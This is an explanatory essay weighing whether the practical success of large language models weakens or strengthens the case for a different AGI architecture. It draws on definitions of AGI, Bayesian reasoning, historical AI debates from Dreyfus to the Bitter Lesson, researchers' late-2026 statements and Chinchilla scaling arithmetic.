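# Does the practical success of large language models weaken or strengthen the case for a different architecture for AGI?

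## What is in dispute, and what the words mean

Elon Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, two days after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still cannot do the driving that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV (2026).

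A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then in other ways. LeCun has argued for years that such models cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Several other well-known researchers share his doubt and have left large AI companies to build something else. The companies that sell LLMs have mostly bet on improving them. Both camps accept that the products work but disagree about what this shows, in good part because people use "architecture" and "AGI" to mean different things.

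### How a current product is made

Most companies keep their training methods private. One exception is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose builders published the data, the code and hundreds of intermediate versions. The report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes each training stage, and the figures below are for the largest model.

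The network is a transformer, a design from 2017 that nearly all leading language models still use. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This model has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through 61 layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from the tokens that came before, and a further operation transforms the result. The network then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. All of this depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. The model has about 375 billion of them and uses about 23 billion for any one token.

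Pretraining sets the weights. The network predicts the next token at every position in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual token xₜ given the earlier ones. The K2 team pretrained its flagship model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and this stage used most of the computing power. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's training data were synthetic, or machine-generated, so the popular description of an LLM as a compressed internet is out of date for this model at least. A shorter stage on better-chosen text then extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

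A pretrained network is good at continuing documents but not yet very useful for carrying out tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL), or trial-and-error learning from a reward signal, makes it much more useful. The K2 team trained five copies of the model on different kinds of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy attempted tasks in a practice environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and the algorithm adjusted the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one, which took a few minutes, and finally trained it on demonstrations. Researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum.

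After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, so a user's correction in one session does not change the network used in the next. Within a session, the model can still adapt to material in its context window, such as instructions, worked examples or a long document. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the weights. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that a truly adaptable system would have to keep acquiring new skills and retain them.

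People rarely use the bare network. They usually use it through a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out a task. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes its example from Anthropic's documentation: Claude Code, the company's programming product, is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness gives the model its instructions, offers it tools, feeds back what the tools return, and controls how much of the history the model sees at the next step. An update to the harness can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) therefore held the model constant across 35 releases of agent software to isolate the harness's effect on quality.

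A harness can have a large effect. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a problem about algebraic groups on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof. GPT-5.5 produced a correct proof in 44 minutes inside a harness called Rethlas, where one agent writes proofs and another checks them for errors. Liu works with the team behind Rethlas and selected the cases, so this example doesn't show how much a harness helps on average.

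### Four meanings of "architecture"

In April 2024 LeCun said that LLMs could never reach human-level intelligence "unless you change the architecture", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. "Architecture" can refer to the network's design, what the network is trained to do, whether it learns after release, or the software around it. Someone can want to change one of these without wanting to change the others.

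A model's network can change without changing what the model is trained to do. The K2 team put a new form of attention into one of its mid-sized models and kept training it to predict the next token. A bigger change may come from OpenAI. The news site Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. A successor to the transformer could still learn by predicting text, in which case it would still be an LLM. Someone can therefore expect the transformer to be replaced, as earlier designs were, without objecting to language models.

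LeCun mainly criticizes the training objective. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact summary of what comes next and skips the raw detail. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that predicting every pixel is not a sensible goal because the physical world is too rich and too random. Despite its name, JEPA leaves the choice of network open, and the versions that Meta built for images and video run on transformers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning until 2026, wants another objective, in which systems learn by trial and error from the start, with no human text to imitate.

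*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights from experience after release. The model would still be a transformer pretrained on next-token prediction, and the only change would be that its weights were no longer frozen.

Some proposals keep the language model but make it one component of a larger system. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that LLMs alone cannot generate truly new ideas. He said developers must combine them with a "symbolic procedure", meaning explicit concepts that a program can manipulate and revise.

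The boundary of this last meaning is blurry. Some models are reportedly trained with a particular harness in mind, and Burnell and colleagues expect that testing a model apart from its tools will become increasingly impractical, partly because companies do not disclose how the pieces fit together. If the harness is part of the architecture, then the industry has already changed the architecture, and sceptics and enthusiasts can both cite the same product as support for their views.

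### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition judges a system by the economic value of the work it can do, regardless of how it works inside. It leaves open which occupations count, how much supervision a system may have and what it may cost to run. OpenAI has recently used the term inconsistently. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In September its president, Greg Brockman, called the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra the start of an "AGI era". OpenAI announced that model without giving a score on GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

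In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems by levels of performance and generality instead of using a single threshold. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person, a "Competent" one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. On this scale, the Go-playing program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso system, while the chatbots of 2024 were general but only Emerging. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for allowing only two values of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of breadth. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also from DeepMind, say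 AGI begins at Competent, which they take as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they propose a score to measure this. The score covers ten abilities, weighted at 10% each, and is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling a film the user showed the system last weekend. The score deliberately excludes physical skill and economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a convention, and they warn that a system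 could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

LeCun would rather drop the term AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who plays poorly by the standard of modern computers. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. The reply is that no real brain has enough, so people can handle only a tiny share of the possible problems. The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues replaces AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks beyond human reach, and is measured by how fast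 it learns. The paper does not say what makes a task useful, which is a considerable gap because the definition depends on usefulness.

### How a definition can settle the argument

How much the theorem and the car from the exchange of 22 November count as evidence depends almost entirely on the definition.

| Definition | Proving a famous theorem | Driving a car |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Counts for little, since few people earn a living this way | Counts for more, since many people do |
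| Google DeepMind's levels | One cognitive task among many | Counts so far as driving is a cognitive task |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Adds nothing, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics | Adds nothing directly, since physical skill is outside the score |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Counts if the system acquired the skill quickly | Counts, and the 20 hours of practice matter most |

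On the Hendrycks definition, then, Musk and LeCun were both citing evidence that leaves the score where it was.

Whether LLMs seem to need a different architecture also depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose an LLM's weights are frozen, but the software around it saves notes to a file and looks them up a week later. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes could count towards its memory. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long context windows and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. The same product can therefore look like progress towards AGI or proof that a part is missing, and no further experiment on it would settle which reading is right.

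On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with software that carried the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, as EconoTimes noted, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

Both definitions also come from people with a commercial interest in how AGI is defined. OpenAI defines it by the work a system can do, and sells systems that do work. LeCun and his co-authors propose measuring speed of adaptation instead. They say this target points towards world models (internal models that predict how the world will change), which LeCun's startup AMI Labs is building, although they add that it dictates no particular architecture. These interests don't make either definition wrong, but Aguilera Briones (2026),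 in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes that anyone who adopts a definition should record who wrote it, who profits from it and who may declare it met.

The same paper uses several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only where AGI meant high performance on a set of tasks. It failed on DeepMind's levels, on the Hendrycks score and on a definition based on learning new skills efficiently. The result on the economic definition was undecided because there was too little evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of the results may already be out of date. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss because they measure different things, though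 better systems could end it by meeting all of them.

### Practical success, and three possible answers

By late 2026, "practical success" includes results in mathematics, programming and computer security as well as popular chatbots. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Liu adds the Riemann hypothesis. Nearly all of this is work on a computer, and most of it came from a model inside a harness.

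Such a record might weaken the case for a different architecture. If the present method keeps solving problems people expected it to fail on, researchers have less reason to start again, and each new success raises the standard an alternative has to meet.

The success of large language models might also strengthen the case for a different architecture. If their capabilities grow this much and certain gaps remain, something in the design probably causes those gaps, and further work on the same design probably won't close them. For example, a system might be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to remember last week's conversation.

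The practical success of LLMs might also be weak evidence either way about whether AGI needs a different architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. In a 2024 interview reported by Hindustan Times, LeCun said LLMs were unquestionably useful but called them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. Their usefulness alone does not refute him, because he had already conceded it.

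The answer may well depend on which of the four meanings of architecture is used. The results of 2026 could make replacing the transformer look unnecessary while making frozen weights look like a more serious defect, because weak reasoning no longer plausibly explains what these systems fail to do.

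## When a working product is evidence about the route to AGI

A success that critics such as LeCun already expected is not evidence against their view. More generally, a success supports the view that language models are enough for AGI only to the extent that it would have been less likely if they weren't.

### How far a success should move anyone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to the view that language models suffice, and thinks that if they do, the successes seen by the end of 2026 had a 0.9 chance of happening. The revised probability is then

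0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × q),

where q is the chance of the same successes if language models do not suffice. With q = 0.6, the result is 0.27/0.69, or about 0.39. With q = 0.1, it is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. With q = 0.9, the successes were equally likely either way and the probability stays at 0.3.

Critics who said that language models would be useful but not enough for AGI had a q of about 0.6, so the successes should change their view slightly. A critic who said the models would fail at serious work had a q closer to 0.1 and has much more to explain.

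People can easily raise q after the result is known. Someone who doubted in 2023 that a language model would ever help prove an important theorem can sincerely remember, in 2026, having doubted only that this would amount to intelligence. A dated prediction prevents that. Enthusiasts need dated predictions as much as critics do, because one who never said what failure would look like can count every success as confirmation.

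How much a success counts as evidence also depends on how it is described. By 2024 almost everyone expected LLMs to be useful for something, but far fewer people expected that one would help prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years. LeCun's concession about usefulness doesn't obviously cover a result like that.

The calculation should also include the remaining failures. Suppose a gap such as the inability to keep learning after release had a 0.3 chance of persisting through all this success if language models suffice, and a 0.6 chance if they do not. Then the 0.39 probability that they suffice drops to about 0.24, below the starting point. The case for a different architecture can therefore be stronger after a run of successes than before it.

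### Dreyfus and the tree

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such forecasts with the programs that existed. The chess program that Simon had built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A geometry program was praised for a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD. In translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary, but government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years without getting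 good translations.

Each time, Dreyfus saw dramatic early success on the easy part of a problem, followed by diminishing returns. Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the first step fallacy, a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In terms of the example above, q was close to 1, because a computer could prove easy theorems whether or not its method led any further.

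The tree image counts against a method only if that method really can't reach the goal, and Dreyfus knew that he had to show this. He started from chess, where a strong player first notices an interesting part of the board and only then works through the moves there one by one. Programs could do only the second step, and the number of positions grows exponentially as a program looks further ahead. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well where the rules are simple and explicit, and badly at chess. He thought they would make no progress with ordinary language or with varied and distorted patterns, which needed computers "of an entirely different sort".

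Simon's and Dreyfus's forecasts were both partly wrong. A computer did become chess champion, but 30 years later than Simon predicted and by a different method from the one he was working on. Dreyfus was right about the programs of 1965 but wrong about what digital computers could do. They now translate ordinary language, which he had ruled out.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert thought Dreyfus's underlying mistake was to treat his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to a critic of LLMs who cannot imagine how predicting text could produce some ability.

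The tree image has another weakness. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a forum post that replaces the tree with Mount Everest, adds that working on a neighbouring problem can be the right choice even when it looks pointless, because it may reveal the key parts of the real problem. So even someone who is sure that LLMs are not a route to AGI might want people to keep working on them for a while.

### A champion that could only play chess

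IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, the method that Dreyfus had expected to fail because there were too many possibilities. Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that this dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. They complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people play.

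Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the researchers who dismissed Deep Blue's win were poor losers, but they had a point about generality. Deep Blue could only play chess, and making it faster would not have changed that. Search later proved useful elsewhere, especially once researchers combined it with learning. Transformer recounts that in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single algorithm to beat specialised programs at several games. AlphaZero learned chess without any examples of chess games.

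Kasparov's defeat was strong evidence against the idea that championship chess needs human-like judgement, because that idea made the result very unlikely. It had little bearing on whether search was a route to AGI, because a machine built only for chess could have won either way.

When a machine does something hard, people can conclude either that the machine is more intelligent than they thought or that the task takes less intelligence than they thought. The second conclusion is clearly right for Deep Blue. It is harder to say which is right for an LLM, because the same model that helps to prove a theorem can also write software and summarise a contract. A critic who compares LLMs to Deep Blue has to account for that breadth.

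### Speech recognition without a grammar

In a 1969 letter, John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, wrote that a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that types whatever it hears, was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He thought engineers should wait until scientists had laid the foundations. Liberman (2010) writes in *Fred Jelinek* that the letter led most American companies and academic researchers to work on very limited problems or leave the field.

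IBM went ahead anyway in 1972, partly because it worried that customers would run out of reasons to buy more computing power. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes the method his group there took from information theory. Given a sound signal A, the system looks for the sequence of words W that makes

P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words in the first place, which lets the system prefer "I ate a pear" to "I ate a pair".

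The group estimated the second factor by multiplying together the probability of each word given the two words before it, using counts from a body of text. Many sensible three-word sequences never occurred in that text, and raw counts would have given them a probability of zero, so the group mixed in the counts for pairs of words and for single words. A linguist whom IBM had assigned to the project offered to "make a little grammar" instead, but never did. Jelinek and his colleagues also felt sure that grammar would improve on such a crude model, but adding parts of speech didn't help. By 1984 their system could take dictation almost in real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, as long as the speaker paused between words.

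Liberman writes that many small improvements over several decades then made speech recognition workable without any major breakthrough. Pierce's forecast failed because he had overestimated what the task required. Hardly anyone concluded that dictation software understood English as a native speaker does.

IBM called its estimate of P(W) the "language model", and today's LLMs still learn to predict what comes next from what came before. Nearly everything else has changed. Neural networks have replaced the tables of counts, and the context has grown from two words to hundreds of thousands of tokens. So IBM's success was good evidence for the training objective but poor evidence for IBM's design. In the same way, the success of LLMs may prove to be good evidence for their training objective but poor evidence for the transformer.

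The group also compared competing methods on fixed test material, using a measure it had chosen beforehand. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later spread this practice across the field, and Liberman rates the practice above all of Jelinek's technical contributions. Choosing a measure in advance, like putting a date on a forecast, makes success harder to redefine later.

### Chomsky, Norvig and two kinds of success

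Most computational linguists eventually moved from logic to statistics. Eugene Charniak, who was among them, said that he and many others had first taken a "false track", according to Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011). But at a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the linguist Noam Chomsky said that sophisticated statistical work on language had succeeded only in a very odd sense, that of "approximating unanalyzed data". In the transcript on Language Log, he compares it to studying how bees communicate without doing the experiments that bee scientists do.

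The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. He spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work before he switched to statistical models, and says he saw nobody switch the other way.

Some of Chomsky's objections were testable claims about what statistical models could do. In 1957 he argued that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order were equally absent from English, so any statistical model would treat them alike. Norvig trained a crude model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Norvig accepts another objection but points out that it applies only to models that see a fixed number of preceding words.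 In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the form of "fiddles" depends on "she", and such a model will lose track of "she" if there are enough "evers" in between.

Chomsky's deeper objection was that such models explain nothing, and engineering success does less to answer it. Norvig gives the example of counting the handshakes when all the Supreme Court justices shake hands with one another. The formula n(n − 1)/2 and a table that lists the answer for every n from 0 to 9 make the same predictions for up to nine justices, but only the formula helps if Congress adds a tenth. Norvig uses this to discuss why people prefer some explanations to others. The example also illustrates why only success on new cases can distinguish a system that has found a rule from one that has stored the answers.

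Chomsky's complaint differs from LeCun's. Chomsky wants to know how people produce language, and a machine could match people at everything without explaining anything about them. Even if he is right that LLMs don't explain human language, they could still reach AGI on any definition that measures performance. Norvig notes that work descended from information theory brings in several trillion dollars a year, while work descended from Chomsky's theories brings in well under a billion. That settles which methods are more useful, but it does little to answer how people produce language or whether LLMs can reach AGI.

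### Neural networks before they worked

In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. He said it was "capable of having original ideas". By 1970 the approach had hardly any money or researchers left, and programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules dominated AI.

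In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran an MIT laboratory that competed with the perceptron projects for funding, published a mathematical critique. They proved that a one-layer perceptron cannot do certain simple tasks without becoming impractically large. One is parity, or deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. The difficulty already appears with two inputs and a single unit that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. The unit must not fire when neither input is active, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input is active alone, so each weight must exceed t. But then the two weights together exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are active. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output removes the problem.

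In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus stress how little Minsky and Papert's proofs covered. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about deeper networks, only an "intuitive judgment" that such networks would lead nowhere, yet nearly everyone in AI treated the matter as closed. Chomsky made much the same mistake when he treated a sound objection to one weak statistical model as an objection to all of them. Anyone who offers a proof today that LLMs cannot do something should check that it covers the systems people use, including their tools and later training.

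Practical success once helped to mislead AI researchers. On early computers, a neural network needed a huge amount of calculation just to tell a horizontal line from a vertical one, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems and seemed close to being useful. Symbolic researchers believed they had won because they were on the right track, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus call a "retrospective illusion". Nobody in 1970 had enough computing power to run large networks, so networks would have performed badly whether or not they were a good route to intelligence. Their poor results were therefore weak evidence against them.

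Every LLM is a neural network with many layers. Neural networks were fashionable again by the late 1980s, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this but said only that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They suspected that common sense would be as hard for networks as it had been for symbolic programs, and that a network might need a humanlike body, with needs and emotions, to generalise as people do.

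### "The Bitter Lesson", quoted by both sides

In a 2019 essay, Sutton draws a general lesson from episodes like these. Researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, so they improve a program by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to do. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and after somewhat longer than a typical research project, a method that uses far more of it, through search or learning, overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers favoured the approach that loses.

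Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, programs that relied on search beat those built on human understanding of the game, and about 20 years later search and learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on expert knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. The vision case is less clear-cut because, as Sutton notes, these networks still use convolution, a design that makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Convolution was itself built in by people who knew it would help, so the difference between a general method and one that relies on human knowledge is a matter of degree.

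Both sides of the dispute over LLMs now quote Sutton's 2019 essay. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people use it to justify scaling up LLMs, which they see as the one proven way to turn vast amounts of computation into knowledge of the world. Sutton replied that LLMs also put in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Both readings fit the essay, since an LLM depends on both massive computation and human writing. According to Transformer, researchers such as Yuan Cao, who want to add explicit concepts to language models, are working in defiance of the essay.

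Sutton's essay is little help in choosing between two methods that both improve with more computation. He also sets no date for the long run, so if a method full of human knowledge is still ahead after ten years, a believer can always answer that methods relying on computation will eventually win. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how many kinds of problems the lesson covers, and what to do about the rest. Sutton's four fields may have been unusually favourable, because a method can make good use of unlimited computation only if its attempts can be scored. A game has a winner, for example, and researchers can compare a transcript with what the speaker said.

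### Why the cases give no base rate

It would help to know what share of past practical successes led to more general abilities. Suppose someone counts early symbolic AI and Deep Blue as dead ends, and statistical speech recognition and neural networks as leading further. If they started with no view about the rate, two out of four would be compatible with anything from about 15% to about 85%.

Even that range is reliable only if the cases are a fair sample, and they are not. Dreyfus collected successes that stalled and Sutton collected methods that won, but few people write about methods that worked modestly for a few years and then faded. The verdicts also depend on the date. Neural networks looked like a dead end in 1970, an open question in 1988 and the basis of an industry in 2026. The cases are not independent either, because the victories in chess, speech and vision and the return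 of neural networks all depended on cheaper computing.

The cases do suggest that forecasters tend to overestimate how much human-like understanding a task requires. Dreyfus thought that good chess needed human-like judgement, and Pierce thought that taking dictation needed a native speaker's understanding, but machines later did both without it. That is a reason to set q higher than experts first would, and so to treat one impressive result, even the proof of a famous theorem, as weaker evidence that language models suffice than it seems at the time. The reason is weaker when one system succeeds in many fields, because Deep Blue and IBM's speech recogniser could each do only one task.

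## The view that language models are the right foundation

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says text models will go all the way to AGI. In April 2026 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, why the company was betting on its text models. Brockman replied that people had long debated how far such models could go, and that "we have definitively answered that question".

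Other defenders of language models are less sure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, but he expects any such ideas to build on existing methods. It helps to judge the two claims separately, because evidence against Brockman's may not weaken Hassabis's.

### Nothing major is missing

When Brockman spoke to Kantrowitz, OpenAI had just discontinued its video generator, Sora, to save computing power for its GPT models. He still admired Sora but said it was on a different "branch of the tech tree" from GPT. He said speech, image generation, coding and scientific work could all share the GPT design, and he took this breadth as a sign that it was the right one. He put OpenAI 70–80% of the way to AGI, by which he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether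 OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes at length a fuller argument that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on 22 November 2026. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 began solving the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Wang reasoned that these problems take more raw intelligence than most engineers and office workers ever need in their jobs, so if models still couldn't do those jobs, they must have lacked something else, such as knowledge of the field, context or practical skill. Companies spent the next two years supplying what was missing, and the models became good at coding and computer security. Now that a model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, he says the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how,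 plumbing, and experimentation".

Wang treats intelligence as a single quantity that competition mathematics measures. This is roughly right for people, because someone who can solve competition problems can usually learn a new job too. But an LLM whose weights stay fixed after release may be able to solve the problems without being able to learn the job. If the ability to acquire know-how is part of intelligence, then the gap Wang attributes to missing know-how is a gap in intelligence.

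Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar forecast in January 2025, quoted by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He named only chips and money as requirements, which suggests he thought no new idea was needed, though he did not say so outright.

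Brockman's position allows for more change than it first seems to. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he said that whether a system is a transformer and whether its memory is in the weights are details. He cares whether it can learn from its user and adapt. He said that two years earlier people thought this would take extremely long context windows, but that letting a model write notes to itself has gone "unreasonably far". If a new network design and a new kind of memory both count as details, very few discoveries could prove him wrong.

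### One or two ideas short

Hassabis told Big Technology in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, though he also saw plenty of headroom in pretraining, later training and letting models think for longer. In a later podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at roughly 50%, and said existing techniques might otherwise scale up to AGI "with some innovation". This forecast is hard to check because he doesn't say how "some innovation" differs from a big idea. He also expects existing methods to keep improving either way, so another year of better models would not show whether a big idea is missing.

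It is harder to tell whether Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds this view. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, as quoted in Transformer, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He clearly thinks that making the same thing bigger is no longer enough, but the remark doesn't show whether he expects research to add to language models or replace them.

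Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he would bet there is another architecture to find that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an older network design. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, because Altman had said fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. It is at least a retreat in tone, but Altman bet that a better design exists, and he doesn't say in the remarks Marcus quotes that AGI needs one.

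### The scaling law of 2022

Much of the confidence in language models comes from a pattern that researchers measured before ChatGPT existed. As a model gets bigger and reads more text, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to their training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

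L is the loss, the average −log p per token, which pretraining lowers. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and B set how much extra loss comes from a finite model and finite text, and α and β set how fast that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

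The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

Doubling both the model and the data gives

1.69 + 0.0660 + 0.1344 ≈ 1.890.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so this 2.4% improvement requires four times as much computation. It raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token from 14.4% to 15.1%, and that probability can never exceed 18.5%.

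The formula's main practical use was to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point where making the model 1% bigger helps as much as adding 1% more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, so model and data should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and so was much too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Many companies now deliberately go far above 20, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

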